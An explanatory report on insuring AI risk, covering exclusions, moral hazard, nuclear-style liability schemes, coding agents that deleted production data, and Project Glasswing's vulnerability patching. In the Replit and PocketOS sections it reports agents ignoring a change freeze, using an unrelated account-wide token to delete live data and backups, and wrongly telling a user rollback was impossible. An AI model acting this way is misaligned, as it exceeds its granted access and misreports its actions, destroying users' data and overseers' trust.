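*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers had filed to adopt AI exclusions by November. Some of them had not yet used the exclusions, so that number overstates how much cover insurers have removed. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers had adopted the ISO forms until policies came up for renewal.

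Exclusions have spread more slowly in cyber insurance. Hinton reports that one insurer, Beazley, explicitly covers AI-driven attacks in its cyber policies, while the research organization RAND found that most insurers still don't mention AI. Phillips criticizes both exclusions and silence. A broad exclusion may let an insurer reject a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause, and silence leaves the customer unsure what is covered.

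Specialist insurers have begun to sell the missing cover. A post by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, lists start-ups including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. The post's author works for AIUC. In 2025 their coverage limits were tens of millions of dollars at most, which is enough for a company whose customer-service agent gives bad advice but not for a developer whose model causes a disaster.

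Allen (2026) makes four proposals for this market in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents, which would give insurers data for setting prices. The state insurance commissioners would set up a working group on AI. Licensed outside firms would verify the safety of AI systems, and the federal government would phase in a backstop modeled on nuclear insurance. The database is probably the least controversial of the four. It would help more with common failures than with catastrophes, which may have no precedent to record.

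### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It warned investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

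Companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over risks they leave out, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But Trout's figures support the point about insurers' limited capacity. The largest property and casualty policies pay out a few billion dollars. A company can get perhaps $20bn of cover by combining several, and the whole American industry has only about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital behind all such policies.

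Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5bn copyright settlement. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can make failures more likely. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance a year of causing a $10m loss, and a precaution costing $50,000 would halve that chance. The precaution saves an expected $100,000, so an uninsured company should buy it. A fully insured company with a fixed premium saves nothing by buying the precaution. This problem, called moral hazard, weakens the motive to limit damage as well as to prevent failures.

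The insurer can restore the company's motive to take the precaution with a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the customer pays. With a $2m deductible, halving the chance of a loss saves the company $20,000, which is still less than the precaution costs. With a $6m deductible, it saves $60,000 and the precaution is worth buying, but the company has much less insurance. Alternatively, if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place, it can take $80,000 off the premium, and both sides gain.

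That check is difficult for AI. An insurer can inspect a sprinkler valve, but it may not know which test results for a model predict fewer claims, and the developer may replace the model during the policy year. Losses can also be hard to investigate. In the AXA XL report that Hinton describes, Joani Green of S-RM warned that ordinary computer logs may not be enough to reconstruct what an AI system did.

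An exclusion removes moral hazard by leaving the whole loss with the company. The company then has good reason to take care, provided it knows about the exclusion and could pay for the loss.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if a court can order them to pay damages but they do not have the money. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences in his 1986 article "The Judgment Proof Problem". A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid accidents that would cost more than that.

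Suppose an AI start-up has $1bn of assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20bn disaster. It can spend $2m a year to halve either the chance of the disaster or the damage it would cause.

| | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | $20m | $1m |
| Prevention, halving the chance | $10m | $0.5m |
| Damage limitation, halving the loss | $10m | $1m |

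Either measure is worth $10m a year to society. Prevention is worth only $500,000 to the start-up, so the company will not pay $2m for it. Damage limitation is worth nothing to the start-up, because a $10bn disaster would bankrupt it, as would a $20bn one. Bankruptcy works like a liability cap set at the value of the company's assets. Damage limitation benefits only the victims until it brings the loss below that cap.

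A small effect works in the other direction. If a disaster happens, the company would have lost the money it spent on prevention anyway, so prevention costs it slightly less than it appears to. With prevention in place, the start-up has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster, so the effect reduces the real cost of its $2m by only $1,000. Trout notes that the effect applies to measures that lower the probability of harm but not to those that reduce its size, and that it hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

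Compulsory insurance can correct the incentive. If the start-up had to insure the full $20bn, a fair premium would be $20m a year. An insurer that could verify either measure would reduce the premium by $10m, so the start-up would spend the $2m to get the discount. The law has to require the insurance, because a company gains little from insuring a liability it could never pay. The government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Theorists disagree about which rule is better. According to Trout, asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how severe it is.

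Studies of environmental liability provide good evidence of the problem outside AI. Trout cites strong results, including those from Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas. Small producers could avoid paying for pollution by going bankrupt, and the environmental record improved after the state required producers to carry insurance.

AI developers' finances have changed quickly. In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay a $20bn claim, that most start-ups probably could not, and that Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October 2026 Anthropic had $131bn on hand and commitments to buy roughly $800bn of computing power. It could now pay a $20bn claim from its own funds.

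The judgment-proof problem remains for larger losses. In a $1 trillion disaster, a developer with $131bn would pay at most 13% of the harm, and compulsory insurance with $20bn of cover would pay only another 2%. Because the insurer would owe $20bn whether the disaster cost $100bn or $1 trillion, it would have almost no reason to care about the difference.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

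In reply to the moral hazard objection, supporters of compulsory insurance argue that insurers can require prevention. An insurer can inspect customers, refuse those who do not meet a safety standard, charge careful customers less, and reject claims from those who break the policy's terms. Insurers can also pay for research that no single customer would fund.

Insurers have sometimes done this well. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* reports that they funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products when electricity created new fire hazards. In 1959, they established the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. The institute rated cars by how well they protect people in a crash, and lobbied for airbags. Both measures limit the damage from crashes without changing how many happen. Deaths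 per mile fell by 90% over the 20th century, although better roads, medicine and laws also contributed.

Monitoring can also reduce accidents. In an American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer once monitoring began. Careful drivers were also more likely to agree to monitoring. Studies have to separate these two effects, since an insurer's monitored customers may have fewer accidents largely because they were more careful to begin with.

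There is also substantial evidence that insurance can fail to prevent harm. Trout cites research finding that car insurance causes moral hazard and that insurers of company directors often fail to discourage misconduct. Insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly taught those employers how to avoid lawsuits, which is easier than improving the workplace. Because liability insurers pay for lawsuits rather than for harm itself, they can profit as much from hiding evidence of negligence as from preventing an accident.

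Cyber insurance is probably the closest comparison to AI insurance, because the risk changes quickly and many customers share the same software. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the US Treasury in a public comment that cyber insurance is not improving customers' security (FDD (2026)). Trout cites a similar finding by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who report that lawyers hired by cyber insurers suppress damaging information after a breach. Other companies then cannot learn from the breach, so protecting one customer from lawsuits can make the next attack more likely.

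Trout argues that insurers do best with a few large customers whose precautions they can observe, under laws that make liability clear and strict. If a company is liable whether or not it was negligent, its insurer gains less from arguing about negligence and more from preventing the accident. Insurers do badly when claims arrive decades after the mistake, as with asbestos, because raising the premium by then may not punish anyone responsible. Frontier AI developers are few and large, which should help insurers, but courts have barely begun to settle what these developers are liable for.

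### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring AI catastrophes. In the 1950s, private companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve both problems. The Act now provides coverage in layers, and in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

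| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the reactor site | Private insurers, in return for premiums | $500m |
| Charges after an accident | The operators of all large American reactors | About $158m per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors, the charges bring the total to around $16bn, which is also the liability cap. The money would arrive slowly, since no operator has to pay more than about $25m per reactor per year. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

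An operator owes the same charge whether the accident happens at its own reactor or a competitor's, so the charge gives it as much reason to worry about its competitors' safety as about its own. According to the newsletter aashishreddy, this is part of the reason the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators police one another. But the institute was founded in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, so fear of another accident may explain its creation as much as the insurance scheme does. The newsletter also reports that the nuclear insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants.

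Critics call the cap a subsidy because the operators keep the profits while the public bears any loss above $16bn. The subsidy is worth the expected loss above the cap. Suppose an accident costs $116bn, leaving $100bn uncovered. The subsidy is then worth $100,000 per reactor per year if such an accident happens once in a million reactor-years, and $10m if it happens once in 10,000. Published estimates differ about as widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at roughly $22m in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. There have been too few large accidents to settle the matter, a difficulty common to all heavy-tailed losses.

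Defenders point out that taxpayers have not paid any compensation for a commercial reactor accident under the scheme. Private insurers paid about $71m in claims and costs for Three Mile Island. A better defense is that the cap matters less than it appears to, because a bankrupt operator would not pay the excess anyway. Without the Act, victims of a large accident could collect only what one operator and its insurers had, which for many operators is well below $16bn. The cap is a subsidy compared with having every operator pay in full, but because operators can go bankrupt, the Act probably gets victims more money than they would receive without it.

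But $16bn may still be far too little. Tokyo Electric has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident, several times the American total.

Price-Anderson also never replaced prevention. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor, inspects it and can shut it down, regardless of the operator's insurance. If AI developers received a liability cap without a comparable regulator, they would have less reason to prevent disasters than they have now.

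### Proposals for AI

Several proposals borrow from this model, including Allen's government backstop and another in the law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants a federal reinsurance program for cyberattacks that would pay only after the industry's total losses reached a set amount. Insurers would keep part of the risk, and the government would later recover its costs from the industry. The federal terrorism backstop also recovers costs from later premiums, as AI Frontiers explains. Recovering costs afterward reduces the subsidy, but a careful company may pay as much as a careless one.

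Trout would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. Companies already risk losing customers over small failures, but the victims of a catastrophe may never have bought the product. A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, would provide the insurance. It would have no competitors to undercut it and would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single company to insure itself, because the company would still bear its own risk. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the research.

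In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) recommends compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to private verifiers. Under the leading verification proposals, the government licenses private organizations, and developers choose one to certify their safety. Weil objects that a developer can choose the most lenient one. An insurer that is too lenient loses its own money, because it has to pay when the developer causes harm. The objection also applies to the licensed verifiers in Allen's plan if developers can choose among them. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* combines compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI with strict liability for some of the harms.

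Weil's argument is strongest for accidents that happen often enough for a lenient insurer to lose money. An insurer that underprices a once-in-a-century disaster will probably collect premiums for decades before anyone finds out. Trout acknowledges that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and that underwriters may gain from policies whose losses will fall on their successors. A monopoly mutual would not have to compete for customers, but the AI developers it insures would own it, so they would ultimately control the organization that inspects them.

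AI insurance is also hard to price. AI Frontiers identifies the lack of historical data as the core problem in insuring AI. Trout replies that insurers have priced other catastrophes, including terrorism and nuclear accidents, when they could at least describe what might go wrong. They struggle with dangers nobody has thought of, though Trout doubts any other institution does better. If that is right, an AI insurer's most useful work may be discovering new kinds of failure, even if its prices are inaccurate.

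A mutual for a handful of developers would also provide very little diversification. If five companies use similar methods, a flaw in one company's model may well exist in the others. If they copied the nuclear scheme and agreed to raise $15bn after an accident, each would owe $3bn, probably just as investors were losing confidence in all five. The richest could afford that, but they could also pay a $15bn claim alone. The main benefit of such a mutual would be its inspections.

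None of these schemes can pay for the worst outcomes. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Weil proposed that courts charge developers for uninsurable disasters before they happen, by adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If $100m accidents are 100 times as frequent as a related $1 trillion disaster, adding $10bn to the damages for each smaller accident would make developers pay, on average, for the disaster too. A developer would then have a reason to prevent the disaster even though it could never pay for it afterward. The method requires courts to estimate the odds of something that has not happened, and it gives developers no reason to prevent a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller accidents.

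## Coding agents that delete data

Most AI failures are much smaller than the disasters insurers cannot cover. A coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on its user's computers, sometimes deletes files or a whole database. A company with a good backup can restore the data and lose only a few hours. Accepting some failures is probably easier to defend with coding agents than anywhere else in AI, because software teams planned for failures long before they used agents.

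### Error budgets, staged release and rollback

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from its handbook on running online services, argues that a service should not aim to work 100% of the time. Each improvement in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the last, and someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% reliable one.

A team instead sets a target, such as being available 99.9% of the time, and treats the other 0.1% as an error budget. BigPanda's *What is an error budget?* calculates that this allows 43.2 minutes of outage over 30 days. Teams may deliberately use those minutes for faster releases or risky experiments. If they use up the budget, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* tells them to stop making changes, except for urgent security and bug fixes, until it recovers.

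The size of the budget depends on what failures cost. In Google's example, a service with $1m of revenue could raise its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The extra 0.09% is worth $900, so the team should spend no more than that on the improvement.

Teams also limit the damage from each failure. In a staged release, they give a new version to a small share of users first, which doesn't make a fault less likely but exposes fewer users to it. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to that version, 1% of all requests fail. If engineers take 30 minutes to notice the fault and restore the previous version, a full release would use up the equivalent of six minutes of total outage, or 14% of the monthly budget, while the staged release would use 18 seconds.

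Google advises engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". Like the steel box around the 787's battery, a rollback can limit the damage before anyone knows what caused the failure.

Stored data needs different treatment. Google's *Data Integrity* points out that a 2 GB file with 99.99% of its bytes intact still contains 200 KB of garbage, which is usually enough to ruin it. Teams therefore keep backups. Automatic duplication can't replace them, because it copies a mistaken deletion to every duplicate. Google's first protection is soft deletion, which hides data for a while before erasing it. Its second is backups, which it recommends storing on different components from the original so that one fault can't destroy both.

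### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live production database. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company report that the database contained executive contacts, and the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs counts 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

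The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, says that a rollback includes database changes. The rollback limited the damage, but a user who believed the agent might never have tried it. Recovery instructions should therefore come from a source other than the agent that caused the problem.

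Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Fortune (2025) lists the technical changes the company announced. The table sorts them by their effect on the deletion of live data.

| Change | Effect | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic separation of development and production databases | An agent working on new code cannot reach live data | Prevention |
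| A planning-only mode | The user can discuss changes without risking the live app | Prevention |
| Better rollback | The user can recover more easily | Damage limitation |
| Refund | Replit bears part of Lemkin's loss | Neither |

If the failure is instead defined as the agent issuing a delete command, separating the databases counts as damage limitation, because the command still runs but destroys only test data.

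Two of the three technical changes were preventive, even though the recovery had worked. Adding prevention is still reasonable when it takes little effort. Once Replit has built the separation, it protects every user with almost no extra work, so it is worth having even if each deletion does little harm.

### PocketOS and the backup in the same place

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched login credential, and it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

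To do that, it needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Three protections failed together:

- Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting one deleted the other. The newest backup that Crane could use was three months old.
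- Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted the volume immediately.
- Cursor's standing instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but nothing enforced them.

The first of these is a common-cause failure, as with the shared control system in the road tunnel. The backup would have protected against the database software corrupting a table, but not against a command that removed the whole volume.

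Railway's account is milder. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the command made the backups "look unavailable" and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by April 27. A copy that the token could not delete had evidently survived, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether one existed.

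A similar accident had happened two months earlier. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted his platform for online courses. He used Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems and keeps a record of them in a "state file". He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. When he copied the old file across, the agent loaded it and told Terraform to destroy everything it listed, which was the live platform rather than the duplicates.

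The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He got back two and a half years of students' work, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Even so, a 24-hour outage is as much downtime as a 99.9% uptime target allows in 33 months.

Crane and Grigorev both recovered their data from copies they did not control and had not known they could use, so neither could have counted on recovery in advance. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Each night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read from that database, which tests whether the backup could limit the damage before he needs it.

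In other cases, backups did not recover all the lost work. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. In October, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) reported that an agent had erased a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

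### How often does this happen?

News reports show that coding agents still delete data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists destructive incidents involving products from Replit, Google, Anthropic and Cursor. Like most counts of AI incidents, the list doesn't show how often this happens, because the total number of tasks is unknown.

Benchmarks have a known number of tasks, but they don't measure ordinary use. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. On system tasks, they made improper changes to the computer's setup, such as installing extra software, in up to 53% of runs. Many of these changes would be easy to reverse.

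*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) found that agents deleted, wiped or truncated data in 51.3% of its cases. It selected cases in which agents did harm, so the figure shows what harmful behavior tends to look like, not how common it is.

*InfraBench* (2026) is closer to real operations work. Reviewers flagged three destructive file operations in the logs from 515 trials. In one, an agent deleted live data from a database it was supposed to repair. Three in 515 is about 0.6%, but the researchers warn that their counts are not a calibrated risk rate, partly because unflagged actions may not have been fully reviewed.

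The true rate for everyday work could be far lower and still matter. If agents deleted something important in one task in 10,000, most users would never see it, but a platform handling a million tasks a day would have 100 such deletions daily.

### What developers now ship

Railway changed its defaults within days of the PocketOS incident. Its API now keeps every deleted volume for 48 hours, as its website already did, and it delays deleting the backups too. Both changes limit damage. To help prevent unwanted deletions, Railway offers agents a separate connection with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects that the user selects. Railway's own agent also prepares destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect.

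An agent using this connection could still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. An agent that finds an old account-wide token can also ignore the new connection and call the API directly, as the one at PocketOS did. The 48-hour delay would still apply in that case, so it is the more dependable of the two protections. Railway also has a setting called Guardrails, but the two policies it offered at the time restricted public network access, not deletion.

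Cursor already advertised guardrails against destructive commands and a Plan Mode that restricts the agent to reading until the user approves. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode was enforced. Crane wrote as an angry customer, but his main conclusion is sound. A model may not follow written instructions, so the access tokens and the API have to enforce the limits.

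### What "undo" cannot reverse

Restoring a database does not undo all the harm done while it was missing. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the records, but the day's work was still lost. The renters had not agreed to rely on an AI agent or on Railway's backups.

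Restoring data can't undo some other actions. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the company loses no data, but the stranger now has a copy. If it pays the wrong supplier, the company may need the supplier or the bank to help recover the money. Google makes a similar distinction in its example of an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures fail to load, engineers fix the fault while the app keeps running, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down. The outage is worth accepting to stop the leak because the service can be brought back later, whereas the leak can't be undone.

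Deletions can also be undone only for a limited time. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed, so a 48-hour recovery window has already closed. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the most difficult involved minor corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks or months later. Keeping deleted data for longer would help, but it conflicts with the duty to destroy data within a reasonable time after users delete it.

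A company can sensibly rely on undoing an agent's mistakes only when their effects stay inside systems it can restore and someone will notice them in time. It could let an agent edit code freely, for example, but require the same agent to get approval for each payment or outgoing email.

### Approving every action or restoring after mistakes

As an illustration, suppose a coding agent takes 50,000 actions a year and one in 20,000 destroys important data, an average of 2.5 such mistakes a year. Restoring the data from a backup costs $2,000 each time, including the disruption. Without a usable backup, the company loses $500,000.

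An engineer could approve every action. At 15 seconds each and $90 an hour, that costs 37.5 cents an action, or $18,750 a year. The table assumes the engineer catches 80% of the mistakes, except in the last row.

| Situation | Average loss per mistake | Yearly loss without approvals | Yearly saving from approvals | Are approvals worth $18,750? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups always work | $2,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | No |
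| Backups always work, but mistakes are ten times as common | $2,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Backups fail one time in 20 | $26,900 | $67,250 | $53,800 | Yes |
| Backups fail one time in 20, and the engineer catches only 20% of mistakes | $26,900 | $67,250 | $13,450 | No |

At the original mistake rate, approvals that catch 80% of mistakes become worth requiring once the average loss per mistake reaches $9,375. The average loss will be that high if backups fail more than about 1.5% of the time. A company that relies on backups instead of approvals therefore needs good evidence that it can restore its data.

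The 80% catch rate is probably optimistic, because the engineer would approve about 20,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. Grigorev saw that his agent planned to use Terraform's destroy command, but he didn't stop it because the plan looked logical to him.

Improving the backups can be a better investment than requiring approval for every action. If the company cuts the backups' failure rate from one in 20 to one in 200, its yearly loss falls from $67,250 to $11,225. That saves more than the approvals would have, and the approvals are no longer worth their cost.

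But these calculations include only the company's own losses. If a permanent loss of data would also cost its customers $1m, the average loss per mistake would be $9,490 even with the better backups, and approving every action would be worthwhile again, though only just. A company that does not have to compensate its customers would leave their losses out of the calculation.

A cheaper approach is to ask for approval only when an action could destroy data. If 1% of actions could, an engineer would review 500 a year, and spending five minutes on each would cost $3,750. Catching 80% of the mistakes would save $4,000 even if the backups always worked. The engineer is also more likely to notice a mistake with five minutes for each check and far fewer requests.

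This works only if the software can recognize a destructive action. The PocketOS deletion was a web request sent from a command line, which a filter looking for familiar delete commands might have missed. Railway's API could recognize it easily, because deleting a volume is one of the API's operations. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation at that point that the agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email.

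## Cyber-capable AI and the patching of software

Backups often let a company restore what its own coding agent deletes, but they help less when a stranger uses AI to break into the company's network and copy its customers' records. AI developers try to keep their most capable models away from people who would do this, but some researchers expect those efforts to fail eventually. They argue that society should make itself harder to harm, so that misuse of a capable model does less damage.

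### The argument for resilience

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this adaptation. They define it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion, that is, with the same number of people able to use it. Controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI, and it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper still presents adaptation as a complement to such controls.

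The policy researcher Helen Toner is more skeptical of controls in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to the fear that AI will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and to the view that developers must therefore keep capable models from spreading. She proposes that society instead prepare during "adaptation buffers", the periods between a capability first appearing and its becoming widely available. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread for good.

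The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go furthest, making resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. A follow-up from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defenses across society. They also object to extraordinary interventions on principle. As Stephen Downes summarizes the argument, such interventions restrict people who are not directly responsible for any harm, because of anticipated harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.

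Whether hardening counts as damage limitation depends on which event is at the center of the bow-tie diagram. Repairing software that a criminal would attack limits the damage if the event is the criminal getting hold of a capable model, but it is prevention if the event is a break-in. Advocates of resilience take the spread of the model as given, so for them hardening is damage limitation.

Encouraging precedents include the motor vehicle, which society learned to live with over the 20th century. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites this example but concedes that AI is spreading unusually fast and widely. A buffer for AI may last only months, far less than the decades it took to make cars much safer.

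### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, software security became a large-scale trial of the buffer idea. Almost all software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit to steal data or take control of a computer. Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting these flaws.

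On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which would give the model to organizations that maintain important software but not to the public. It named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as partners. The first group included about 50 organizations in total.

In June 2026, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, which is in effect an estimate of how long the buffer will last. It warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

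The partners found flaws quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by May 22. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

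Outsiders cannot check how many flaws most partners have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*). Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, is easier to follow because anyone can read its code. Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes running totals on a dashboard. The table compares figures from May and November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith 2026) copied the May figures from the dashboard, except for the count of possible flaws, which comes from Anthropic. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

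| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, patching the other 4,458 would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without an outside check will be mistaken, and other reports describe real bugs that maintainers do not think worth fixing.

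*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher and counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while its total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. That broader count has risen by 208 from the 421 that VulnCheck noted in September, so patching has not stalled. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

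VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic. The low number may mean that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck believes, but it could also mean that the head start worked and defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

### From discovery to attack

A flaw stops being dangerous only when the people who run the software have installed a fix. Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm and report it, write a patch and get users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and exploit it.

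AI has made finding software flaws much faster, so the first delay for defenders is now checking them. Six outside security firms do this for Anthropic by reproducing each flaw and judging its severity. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step, and says it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws.

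According to Anthropic's May update, high- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only the bugs already patched, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. The typical time for all 530 must be longer. Companies repairing their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

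Installing patches is slower still. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's. That figure probably reflects how long organizations take to apply fixes. Anthropic's total of 629 counts patches that exist, and the company cautions that users may not have widely installed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in the same magazine, covers the maintainers' side of the project.

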